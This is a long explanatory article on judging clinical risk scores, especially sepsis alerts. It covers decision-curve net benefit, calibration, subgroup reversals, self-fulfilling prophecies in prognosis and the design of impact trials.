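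The rule has zero net benefit at a threshold of 9.8%, which is also its positive predictive value. These are always equal because net benefit is above zero when TP × (1 − *t*) is larger than FP × *t*, which rearranges to TP/(TP + FP) > *t*. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, adds that a model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone when the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. In the example, 40 of the 8,370 unflagged patient-days involved sepsis, or 0.48%. The alerts are therefore worth following for any response with a threshold between 0.48% and 9.8%.

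In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, positive predictive values were 13% to 26%, so acting on every flag makes sense only if the response is worth making at those risks or lower. The break-even point also depends on whether staff respond to each patient or each alert. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, it was 14.5% per patient but 4% per alert, so the 4% figure applies if staff respond separately to each alert.

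A net benefit as close to zero as −0.0003 could easily be due to chance. With 1,630 alerts, the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from about 8.4% to 11.3%, so the true net benefit at a 10% threshold could be positive or negative. Hoessly recommends showing this uncertainty. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues argue that it shouldn't usually affect the choice, just as a person in a hurry should take the bus route with the shorter average time even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is reasonable when a hospital has to choose now. If the hospital could first collect more data by running a score silently, it can use the uncertainty to decide whether to do so, which the guide also accepts.

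### Reading a decision curve

The result at 10% is negative because the alert level is too low. On the bell curves used earlier, the alert goes off when a patient's risk reaches about 2.4%, so staff respond to many patients whose risk is well below 10%. The score can still be useful at the 10% threshold. If the hospital flagged only patients with a risk of at least 10%, the score would catch about 103 of the 200 cases with 321 false alerts, and its net benefit would be about 0.0067.

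A decision curve makes this adjustment at every threshold. Researchers choose a threshold from the reasonable range, flag the patients whose predicted risk is at or above it, count the true and false positives, and calculate the net benefit. They repeat this for thresholds across the range and plot the results. The graph also has a flat line at zero for treating no one and a falling line for treating everyone, which crosses zero where the threshold equals the event rate. A model is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

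A yes-or-no test gives the same numbers of true and false positives at every threshold, so its net benefit changes only with the weight given to false positives. In the 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical blood marker in 100 men with suspicious results on a standard prostate test, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. The marker is positive in 72 men and finds 22 of the cancers. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.164, compared with 0.167 for a biopsy in every man. At 20%, the marker has the higher net benefit, 0.095 compared with 0.063. The two are equal at about 11%, which is the proportion of men with a negative result who have cancer (3 of 28). The marker therefore helps only men and doctors who are fairly reluctant to do a biopsy. A test with a higher net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20% would be useful whatever their preferences.

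Readers should choose the threshold before looking up the net benefit, but some researchers use the curve to choose the threshold. Kerr and colleagues point out that this can't work, because a curve can be drawn from predictions and outcomes alone, and these contain no information about how much a treatment helps or harms. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* makes this mistake when it reports an "optimal" threshold of 50% for predicting sepsis, septic shock and death in a prospective group of patients. Using a 50% threshold assumes that a needless treatment is as bad as a missed case, which few doctors would accept for sepsis. The sepsis model did have a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one across the thresholds tested. For septic shock and death, however, the net benefit at 50% was close to zero.

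### What net benefit adds to the AUROC

Two models with the same AUROC can differ greatly in net benefit. The hypothetical alert rule and the ovarian tumour model ADNEX both have an AUROC of 0.91, but at a 10% threshold the alert rule's net benefit is just below zero, while Van Calster and colleagues found 0.44 for ADNEX. Most of this gap comes from the event rate. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX study had a malignant tumour, so even performing the larger operation on every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that, using ADNEX was equivalent to correctly treating about 14 more women per 1,000, a gain that cannot be calculated from the AUROC alone.

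Net benefit can also settle the choice when one model discriminates better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes a comparison of two models for deciding on prostate biopsies. One had an AUROC of 0.67 but was poorly calibrated, and the other had an AUROC of 0.61. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%. Almost no one would set it that high, so doctors had no reason to use either model.

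Poor calibration puts patients on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, which lowers net benefit. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, the threshold is 6% and the model predicts twice the real risk, so patients with a real risk of 3% to 6% get a treatment they would be better off without. If the overestimates are large enough, using the model is worse than treating no one. A model that underestimates risk can be worse than treating everyone, because it leaves out patients who need treatment.

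Recalibration can sometimes give a model a net benefit it lacked. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes a model that predicts low blood sodium in older adults. Before recalibration, its decision curve showed no net benefit at any threshold. Afterwards, it showed a benefit at thresholds of about 0.1% to 0.2%, equivalent to two correct detections per 10,000 people screened. From about 0.5% upwards, it was no better than treating no one. The recalibrated model is therefore useful only for a response mild enough that staff would offer it to 500 people to reach one who needs it.

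### What the calculation assumes

Net benefit assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the response and nobody below it does. In practice, as Vickers and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper, an anxious doctor might order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. Staff may also ignore alerts after many false ones. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest adding studies that measure what doctors do and what happens to patients.

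Net benefit also assumes that the gain from treatment is known. Suppose staff set a 5% threshold for the alert rule because they believe that treating a patient with sepsis early does 19 times as much good as a needless treatment does harm. If early treatment helps only half as much as they believe, the correct threshold is 9.5%, and the net benefit drops from 0.0083 to 0.0005. If it helps a third as much, the threshold is 13.6% and following the alerts does more harm than good, even though the score's predictions haven't changed. If early treatment doesn't help at all, even perfect predictions can't make the alerts beneficial. A positive net benefit is therefore not evidence that the treatment works, because the calculation assumes that it does.

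Another assumption is that every true positive is worth the same, even when doctors are already treating the patient. In the 2021 study of Epic's first model, only one in 38 flagged hospitalisations involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. If the alert is meant to speed up antibiotics, only those patients count as true positives, and the break-even threshold falls from 12% to 2.6%.

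The usual comparisons, treating everyone and treating no one, are also too easy for a sepsis score to beat. Hospitals do neither, because doctors already treat the patients they suspect have sepsis. A fairer test would count the true and false positives from doctors' own decisions, calculate the net benefit of those decisions at the same threshold, and check whether adding the score increases it.

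### When some patients gain more than others

Net benefit gives one figure for a whole population and assumes that all patients with the event gain equally from treatment. When that assumption is wrong, the policy with the higher net benefit can leave patients worse off on average, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*.

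Their derivation compares net benefit with utility, the patients' average wellbeing on a scale such as quality of life from 0 to 100. Within one group, the difference in utility between two policies is *G* times the difference in net benefit, so the same policy comes out ahead on both. Now suppose there are two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ patients, gains from treatment of *G*₁ and *G*₂, and the same threshold. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the differences in net benefit between the model and treating everyone in each group, the overall differences are:

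difference in net benefit = (*n*₁*D*₁ + *n*₂*D*₂) / *N*

difference in utility = (*n*₁*G*₁*D*₁ + *n*₂*G*₂*D*₂) / *N*

Net benefit weights each group only by its size, while utility also weights it by how much its patients gain. The two measures can conflict only if *G*₁ and *G*₂ differ and the model is better in one group but worse in the other.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 100,000 people, half of whom have a disease. A model has 98% specificity in both groups, but it misses more cases in the group that gains more from treatment.

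| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from treating a person with the disease | 60 | 45 | |
| Harm from treating a person without it | 4 | 3 | |
| Decision threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| Net benefit, model | 0.4493 | 0.4893 | 0.4693 |
| Net benefit, treating everyone | 0.4667 | 0.4667 | 0.4667 |
| Average quality of life, model | 93.96 | 89.02 | 91.49 |
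| Average quality of life, treating everyone | 95.00 | 88.00 | 91.50 |

Overall net benefit favours the model, but average quality of life is higher if everyone gets treatment. The paper adds the two groups' averages together, which gives 182.98 for the model and 183 for treating everyone. The overall averages differ by only a hundredth of a point, so the example proves that a reversal can happen, but not that it would matter much. Choosing a policy for each group separately makes a bigger difference. Treating everyone in group 1 and following the model in group 2 would raise the average to 92.01, half a point above either policy applied to both.

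In the researchers' real example, the conclusion held. They used SCORE2, a European model that predicts a person's 10-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. At a 3% risk threshold for starting cholesterol-lowering drugs, the model's net benefit compared with treating everyone was 0.0035 higher among women but 0.0016 lower among men. Overall, it was 0.0009 higher. Treating everyone would have had the higher utility only if men gained at least 2.16 times as much from the drugs as women, a critical ratio that the researchers call the K-value. The ratio estimated from a meta-analysis of trials was 1.87, so using the model was still better. The margin is small, since a relative risk reduction of 12% in women instead of the estimated 15% would have reversed the result. The researchers chose the 3% threshold because it produced conflicting results for women and men, and they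 suspect that poor calibration in men caused the conflict. If so, recalibrating the model should remove it.

Researchers have disagreed about how soon to look at subgroups. Kerr and colleagues recommended a separate decision curve for each group with its own benefits and harms. In their simulation, a model's net benefit at a 40% threshold was 0.196 in the whole population but 0.143 in the subgroup for which that threshold was appropriate. In a 2017 exchange with Kerr's group, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg advised starting with the whole population. Wang and colleagues report that the three wanted compelling evidence before drawing different conclusions for different subgroups, because subgroups often have too little data.

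The disagreement is now narrower than it looks. Van Calster and Steyerberg also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which accepts the whole population as a reasonable starting point when subgroup estimates are imprecise. It recommends checking only groups that are large enough to affect the overall result or likely to gain different amounts from treatment, along with minority groups where fairness is a concern. For a sepsis score, an obvious check is to compare patients who are in septic shock with those who are not. If using the score is the better choice in both groups, differences in how much they gain from treatment can't reverse the overall result. If it is better in only one, the hospital needs to know how much more one group gains from early treatment than the other, which a validation study of the score can't show.

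## Why an accurate score can be useless or harmful

A validation study compares predictions with what happened to patients under the care they received. It cannot show what would have happened under different care, which is what a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know. The benefit of a treatment is the difference between the patient's risk without it and the risk with it, and an ordinary risk score estimates neither. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as a risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors keep treating similar patients as they did in the past.

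### Risk under current care

One example is a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia, to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had often treated these patients intensively and they had done well. Sending them home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

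QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to help decide who should take a statin, has the same problem. It estimates a person's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers did not account for statins that people started during follow-up. A person can therefore seem to be at low risk because similar people later took a statin, even though the person's risk without one may not be low.

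Adding the treatment to the model as an input does not fix this. A New Zealand model built on data from more than 400,000 people predicts an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a woman who smokes, has a particular set of test results and takes blood pressure drugs. Changing only the drug entry lowers her predicted risk to 8%, but she should not stop taking them. The likely explanation is that people on these drugs had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk but was not included in the model. This is an example of confounding, in which something that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

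Other developers use only data from patients who had the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict death in patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. All 58 included only patients who received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model can estimate the risk of dying on ECMO, but it cannot estimate how much ECMO would change a patient's risk of dying, because its data include no patients who went without it.

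### High risk is not the same as high benefit

Hospitals usually direct alerts at the patients with the highest risk, assuming they have the most to gain. This is sometimes true. If a treatment halves every patient's risk of death, a 90% risk falls by 45 percentage points and a 10% risk by only 5. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* that benefit depends on risk in many clinical situations. They cite a reanalysis of 32 large trials in which the effect of treatment differed substantially between patients at different predicted risks.

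However, the sickest patients do not always gain the most. If a treatment halved the odds of death instead of the risk, it would lower a risk of 50% to 33%, but a risk of 95% only to 90%, so patients at medium risk would gain more than those at the highest risk. A validation study cannot distinguish a treatment that halves the odds from one that halves the risk, because it measures only the risk under current care.

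Patients with the same risk can also differ in how much they benefit from treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compare patients who are all likely to die without ECMO in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but it might be worthwhile, despite the high risk, for someone who has already had one. When intensive care patients are already on full treatment, staff may have little to add even if an alert is correct.

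### From true alerts to deaths averted

The hypothetical alert rule from the earlier sections produced 160 true alerts in 10,000 patient-days. Suppose that each one concerns a different patient and that 30% of them are news to staff. Staff act on half of those, a quarter of the patients involved would die without earlier treatment, and earlier treatment cuts deaths by a tenth. These rates are illustrative and do not come from a study. The number of deaths averted is:

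160 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.6

Of the 160 alerts, 48 give clinicians new information and 24 lead to action. Six of those 24 patients would otherwise have died, and earlier treatment saves 0.6 of them on average. In a hospital with 500 occupied beds, that would prevent about 11 deaths a year, which is well worth doing. But if a quarter of all 200 patients with sepsis would otherwise die, 0.6 is only 1.2% of those 50 deaths.

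The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Deaths averted per 10,000 patient-days |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| The score catches all 200 cases instead of 160 | 0.75 |
| 10% of true alerts are news instead of 30% | 0.20 |
| Staff act on 90% of the alerts that are news instead of 50% | 1.08 |
| Earlier treatment cuts deaths by a quarter instead of a tenth | 1.50 |
| Earlier treatment makes no difference | 0 |

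Perfect sensitivity would avert only 0.15 more deaths, while persuading staff to act on 90% of the informative alerts would avert 0.48 more. A developer who has already reached 80% sensitivity might therefore do more good by improving how staff respond to alerts than by improving the model. Which patients the score finds also matters more than how many it finds. In the third row, a score that mostly flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis loses two thirds of its benefit.

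The rates probably depend on one another, although the multiplication assumes they do not. Patients whose sepsis staff have missed may look less ill than other patients with sepsis, and fewer than a quarter of them might die. But they could gain more from earlier treatment, because nobody has started treating their sepsis.

The calculation also leaves out the 1,470 false alerts. If staff gave the treatment after half of them, 735 patients would receive it needlessly. A fatal side effect rate of one in 1,225 would then cancel the 0.6 deaths averted. Few treatments for suspected sepsis are likely to be that dangerous after a single dose, but the margin is small enough that a hospital should count harms as well as lives saved.

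### How a harmful score can look accurate

A score wastes staff time if it doesn't change patients' care. If it leads clinicians to direct treatment away from the patients who need it, those patients can die, and the score's AUROC can rise at the same time. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens.

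In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital is now withholding radiotherapy from the patients it helped and giving it to patients it doesn't help. The patients who lost it die even sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model seem more accurate.

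The formal version is deliberately limited to one treatment, which a patient either gets or does not, and one outcome, which either happens or does not. One yes-or-no characteristic, such as fast tumour growth, divides the patients into two groups. Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

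Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if either group has worse outcomes than it had before the model came into use. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC afterwards is at least as high as before. Their definition of self-fulfilling is narrower than the everyday meaning, in which a prediction helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. A model that meets it need not be harmful, because it can do so when patients with a good prognosis do even better than before.

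A score's AUROC can rise even as its use harms patients. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each receive a treatment, and 70 survive in group A and 50 in group B. A score correctly predicts these survival rates, and the hospital decides to treat only group A because it has the better prognosis. Without the treatment, only 30 patients in group B survive. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of survivors who are in group A) and specificity (the share of deaths that are in group B). Both increase when more patients in group B die, so the AUROC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70.

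| | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors in group B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 70/120 = 0.58 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| Specificity | 50/80 = 0.63 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |

The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but 20 more patients die. A hospital that judged the score by its AUROC would conclude that the score was working better than expected.

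The paper proves that, in general, the AUROC can't fall if a treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis. This holds however accurate the model was at first, so neither a high AUROC in past data nor a successful external validation rules out harm. If doctors previously treated everyone, the policy makes patients worse off by taking a helpful treatment away from those with a poor prognosis. If doctors previously treated no one, it makes patients better off by giving the treatment to those with a good prognosis.

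Van Amsterdam and colleagues list all the possible combinations:

| Whom the hospital treats after adopting the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

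In the table, treatment changes for only one group, and the AUROC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. In the top row, the patients with a poor prognosis lose treatment, so the gap can widen only if they do worse. In the bottom row, those patients gain treatment, so the gap narrows if the treatment helps them. A rising AUROC means harm in two of the four situations and benefit in the other two.

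The researchers also ran simulations with different group sizes, risks and treatment effects. They found harmful models whose AUROC stayed stable or rose, even when treatment effects were not extreme or the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some of these cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

In the numerical example, checking calibration would have revealed a problem, because the score predicted 50% survival in group B and only 30% survived. But good calibration after a hospital starts using a score doesn't show that the score is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed the outcome it predicts. The model gives each group the same prediction in both periods, so if that prediction equals the group's event rate both times, the rate has not changed. Either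 doctors did not change the group's treatment, or the change did not affect the event rate.

The paper's conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions goes slightly too far, because the proof covers only the outcome the model predicts. If doctors stop giving a treatment that wasn't working, survival stays the same, but patients avoid the side effects and the hospital saves money.

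Real hospitals are also more complicated than this setting, because doctors already treat some patients before a sepsis score arrives and the score takes many values instead of two. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the score may then help as many as it harms, which would leave calibration unchanged even though many outcomes had changed. A measured AUROC can also change by chance or because different patients arrive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complex settings to future work, and they recommend their table only for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without proper evaluation. Their proofs show that accuracy after adoption can mislead, but not how often it does.

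### When a prediction leads doctors to stop treatment

The danger is greatest when staff respond to a poor prognosis by doing less. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma because their brain has gone without oxygen. If tests point to severe brain damage, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that if the doctors wrongly predicted a poor outcome, the death makes their prediction look right, so nobody can learn from the mistake. Doctors who wrongly predict a recovery discover their error because they continue treatment.

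Some of these patients would have died or stayed unconscious anyway, and others would have recovered. The record looks the same in both cases, so it can't show how often the test was wrong. Doctors could find out by keeping every patient on life support, but that would prolong treatment for people who would probably not want it. Mertens and colleagues accept that withdrawal is often the right decision for the patient, even though it prevents doctors from learning whether the test was right.

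A well-calibrated score can still be harmful. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* points out that if 1,000 patients each have a predicted mortality of 90%, about 100 will survive, as the score predicts. If doctors withdrew life support from all 1,000, those 100 would die too. A score retrained on these deaths would then give a predicted mortality close to 100%.

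A decision that was once correct can become self-fulfilling as medicine advances. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023), a review by Balcarcel and colleagues, lists this as one of four ways machine learning can create or entrench self-fulfilling prophecies. In their hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so that patient does not get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. Five years later, the hospital retrains the model on its own records and the prediction drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the hospital has no evidence of this because it stopped giving them ECMO.

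Nobody can count how many patients have died because of a mistaken prognosis, but researchers have estimated how many might have recovered. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited treatment for some of them. The researchers asked groups of three or four experts to review all 1,431 cases and estimate how likely each patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive if life support had continued.

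In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This figure overstates the problem relative to the other results, because it relies on the most optimistic reviewer and a very low threshold. The median estimate was below 1%. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all the reviewers did so in only 18 cases, or about 1%. Most of these patients would probably not have recovered, but some might have. The experts could be too pessimistic, because they knew the patients had died and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal of life support is common. Their estimates can't be checked against what would have happened if treatment had continued.

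These deaths also affect the models trained on them. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, built two kinds of model with data on 1,254 patients. When doctors withdrew life support, the first kind treated whether the patient would have woken as unknown, and the second recorded that the patient did not wake. The second kind consistently predicted lower chances of waking for patients who were likely to have life support withdrawn. The first kind may overestimate those chances, because it assumes that patients taken off life support would have done as well as similar patients who stayed on it, although doctors may have seen signs of damage that the data lacked. The true chances probably lie between the two predictions.

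*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides some reassuring evidence. Doctors kept some patients on life support despite poor test results and followed them for a long time, and none made an unexpected late recovery. But the doctors combined several tests and in most cases waited at least seven days, so their result supports a slow and careful protocol, not an early score. In the 2025 study, half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

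Hiding a new test's results from staff keeps it from influencing their decisions, but they may still withdraw life support because of an older test that is wrong. If the new test makes the same mistake, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction for both. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test, which measures the brain's electrical response to nerve stimulation. A review they cite found that only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding the results of the test being studied. Some trials now take precautions, including TEMP-CARE, which studies temperature control after cardiac arrest. Its protocol, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, rules out withdrawing life support for a presumed poor outcome until an independent doctor has assessed the patient, at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial.

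### When a score looks worse because it works

A score that helps patients can seem to lose accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a score that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a high score with fluids and a steroid. If this works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

The effect can be large. Suppose that shock would develop in 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients, and that a score identifies the two groups correctly, giving it an AUROC of 0.74. Staff then start treating the high-risk group, and only 20 of them develop shock. Treatment has prevented 30 cases, but the score's AUROC has dropped to 0.60 and its positive predictive value from 50% to 20%. If treatment reduced the high-risk group's cases to 10 as well, the AUROC would be 0.50, no better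 than chance. If the hospital then switched the score off, high-risk patients would go untreated and 40 more of every 100 would develop shock.

Retraining the score could do the same damage more slowly. In the new data, patients with these warning signs would rarely go into shock, so the updated score would stop flagging them and staff would stop treating them. The pneumonia model made the same mistake when it rated patients with asthma as low risk because they had received good care. Once shock became common again, the next update would restore the warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this pattern oscillation.

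Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a successful response to alerts could also explain poor results such as those of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because staff respond to a sepsis alert mostly by treating sepsis sooner, and treated sepsis still counts as a case. If anything, visible alerts can make a sepsis score look better than it is, because they prompt the orders that define a case.

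A hospital can't tell from a change in accuracy alone whether a score is helping patients, harming them or just being used on a different mix of patients. It also needs to record who saw each alert, what they did and what happened to the patient. If accuracy falls while staff respond to most alerts and fewer patients deteriorate, the score may well be working. The hospital should investigate urgently if flagged patients get less treatment and more of them die, even if accuracy has risen. Even with these records, a comparison with the previous year could mislead, because other treatments and the mix of patients may have changed too.

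When a hospital runs several models, one model's alerts change the data that others learn from. After a simulation study of this problem, its lead researcher recommended in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that health systems track every patient whom a prediction has affected. Developers could then leave those patients out of later training data or give them less weight, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes for deaths after a prediction that treatment was futile. However, the patients who remain are unusual. If doctors nearly always follow the score, the few high-risk patients whom they treated differently may have had features that the record does not capture.

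### Modelling the risk under each treatment

The most direct way to address these problems is to predict what the doctor needs to know, which is the patient's risk under each treatment option. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend these "predictions under interventions". Instead of a single sepsis risk, a doctor might see a 12% risk of death with antibiotics now and 13% if the doctor waits for test results. These figures would show that immediate treatment has little benefit, while a single high score might suggest a large one.

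Randomised trials of the treatment are the best source of data for such a model. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients similar, so the difference in their outcomes is the effect of treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients hospitals see. Philipona and colleagues compared two ways of using trial data. Risk modelling first estimates each patient's risk without treatment, then how the benefit varies with that risk. Treatment-effect modelling lets every patient characteristic change the benefit separately. Risk modelling was more accurate in most of their simulated trials, which had 500 to 5,000 participants, though its advantage shrank as the trials got larger. However, risk modelling can't detect a characteristic that changes how well a treatment works without affecting the patient's risk.

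Developers can also use ordinary hospital records, but they have to account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In sepsis, this includes how ill the patient looked to the doctor at the bedside, which records capture poorly. Developers also need to know when each treatment started and stopped. If they miss an important factor, the model can make a helpful drug look harmful, as the New Zealand model did, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

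Even when a model accounts for its own influence, accurate predictions don't guarantee better outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes models that take their own prediction as an input and so learn how it changes the outcome. Their accuracy improved greatly in simulations, but the same model could push outcomes in different directions depending on the rule for choosing which prediction to show.

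Another reply is that a score only provides information and the doctor still makes the decision. Van Geloven and colleagues accept ordinary risk scores for purposes such as planning care or supporting patients psychologically. Balcarcel and colleagues also see less need for causal methods when a score is used only to estimate risk, but they warn that the problem returns as soon as the score influences treatment, even indirectly. Hospitals install sepsis and deterioration alerts to prompt staff to act, so this defence does not cover the scores that matter most in intensive care.

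Even if a model estimates the effect of treatment correctly, we don't know from that whether staff will follow its advice, or what they will stop doing while they respond to its alerts. Van Geloven's and van Amsterdam's groups therefore both want trials that randomly assign hospitals or clinicians to work with or without the model, and then compare their patients' outcomes.

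## How a trial tests whether a tool helps patients

A trial of a risk score randomly assigns patients to one of two groups, or arms. In the first arm, staff see the score and have a set response for when it passes the alert level. In the second, staff give usual care while the software calculates the score but hides it. Because the assignment is random, the tool is the likely reason if more patients survive in the first arm than chance can explain.

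### What each arm gets

Usual care is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to install a risk score, because its doctors already spot many of the patients who need help. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) describe their trial of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They randomised 79 anaesthetists in Utrecht, who treated more than 12,000 patients over two years, to either see or not see each patient's predicted risk on screen. The anaesthetists who did not see it still gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk. A comparison with no prevention at all would have wrongly attributed the benefit of those drugs to the model.

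Researchers can calculate the score for patients in the control arm without showing it to anyone. This lets them identify the control patients who would have triggered an alert and compare them with the patients whose alerts staff saw.

In Utrecht, anaesthetists who saw patients' predicted risks of nausea and vomiting gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea and vomiting. Kappen and colleagues could not work out why, because the trial had tested several things together. The predictions may have been too inaccurate, the extra drugs too few, or the drugs less effective than thought. The team later added a treatment recommendation to the displayed risk, and in a second, non-randomised study both prescribing and nausea improved. A trial result therefore applies to a whole package, including the model, alert level, display, training and response, and may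 not hold for a hospital that buys the same model but writes its own response.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, argue that "model-guided care versus usual care" is too vague a description of what a study compares. They separate three steps: whether the model's recommendation enters the clinician's thinking, what the clinician decides, and what treatment the patient gets. A doctor may read an alert and overrule it, or order a drug that the patient never receives. The framework has one strategy without the model and four with it:

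| | Staff carry out every decision | Usual obstacles to treatment remain |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians always follow the model | Strategy 1 | Strategy 3 |
| Clinicians may overrule the model | Strategy 2 | Strategy 4 |

A trial in an ordinary hospital normally compares care without the model to care in which doctors see the model's score and decide what to do. A net benefit calculation assumes that doctors always follow the model's recommendation. The two can therefore give different results for the same score without either being wrong. Always following the model isn't necessarily best for patients, since a doctor who overrules a bad recommendation may spare someone a needless treatment.

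A strategy's effect depends on which patients doctors follow the model for, so reporting only how often they follow it doesn't fully describe the strategy. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in half of the patients and does nothing for the other half. Doctors could follow the recommendation for 90% of the patients who benefit and 50% of the rest, or for 50% of those who benefit and 90% of the rest. Overall adherence is 70% in both cases, but the first pattern prevents four more bad outcomes per 100 patients.

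To find out which part of a package works, researchers usually need a different comparison. If the control wards hold the same bedside huddle but use NEWS2, the paper early warning score, to decide when to call it, any difference between the arms comes from replacing one score with the other. Janse, Stel and colleagues (2024) add in *When impact trials are not feasible* that an ideal trial would have several arms with different decision thresholds, because the best threshold is often unknown. Every extra arm needs more patients, so most researchers have to test a single package.

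### Blinding, outcomes and harms

Staff have to see an alert to act on it, so they know which group of the trial they are in, but patients and the people who follow them up don't need to know. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which some clinicians had an AI adviser in their record system and others did not. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who followed them up 3 and 14 days later knew which group a patient was in.

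Blinding matters less when the outcome is death from any cause, because what staff know doesn't affect whether they record a death. It matters a great deal for a diagnosis of sepsis, because an alert prompts the tests and antibiotics that define a case. For example, a ward might have 100 recognised cases of sepsis and 20 deaths among them. If an alert leads staff to recognise another 25 milder cases, in patients who would have survived anyway, mortality among patients with sepsis falls from 20% to 16%, although the same 20 people die. Researchers avoid this error by counting deaths among everyone admitted, or among everyone whose score passed the alert level, whether or not staff saw the alert. They should also count deaths up to a fixed day, since deaths in hospital can fall just because patients leave earlier.

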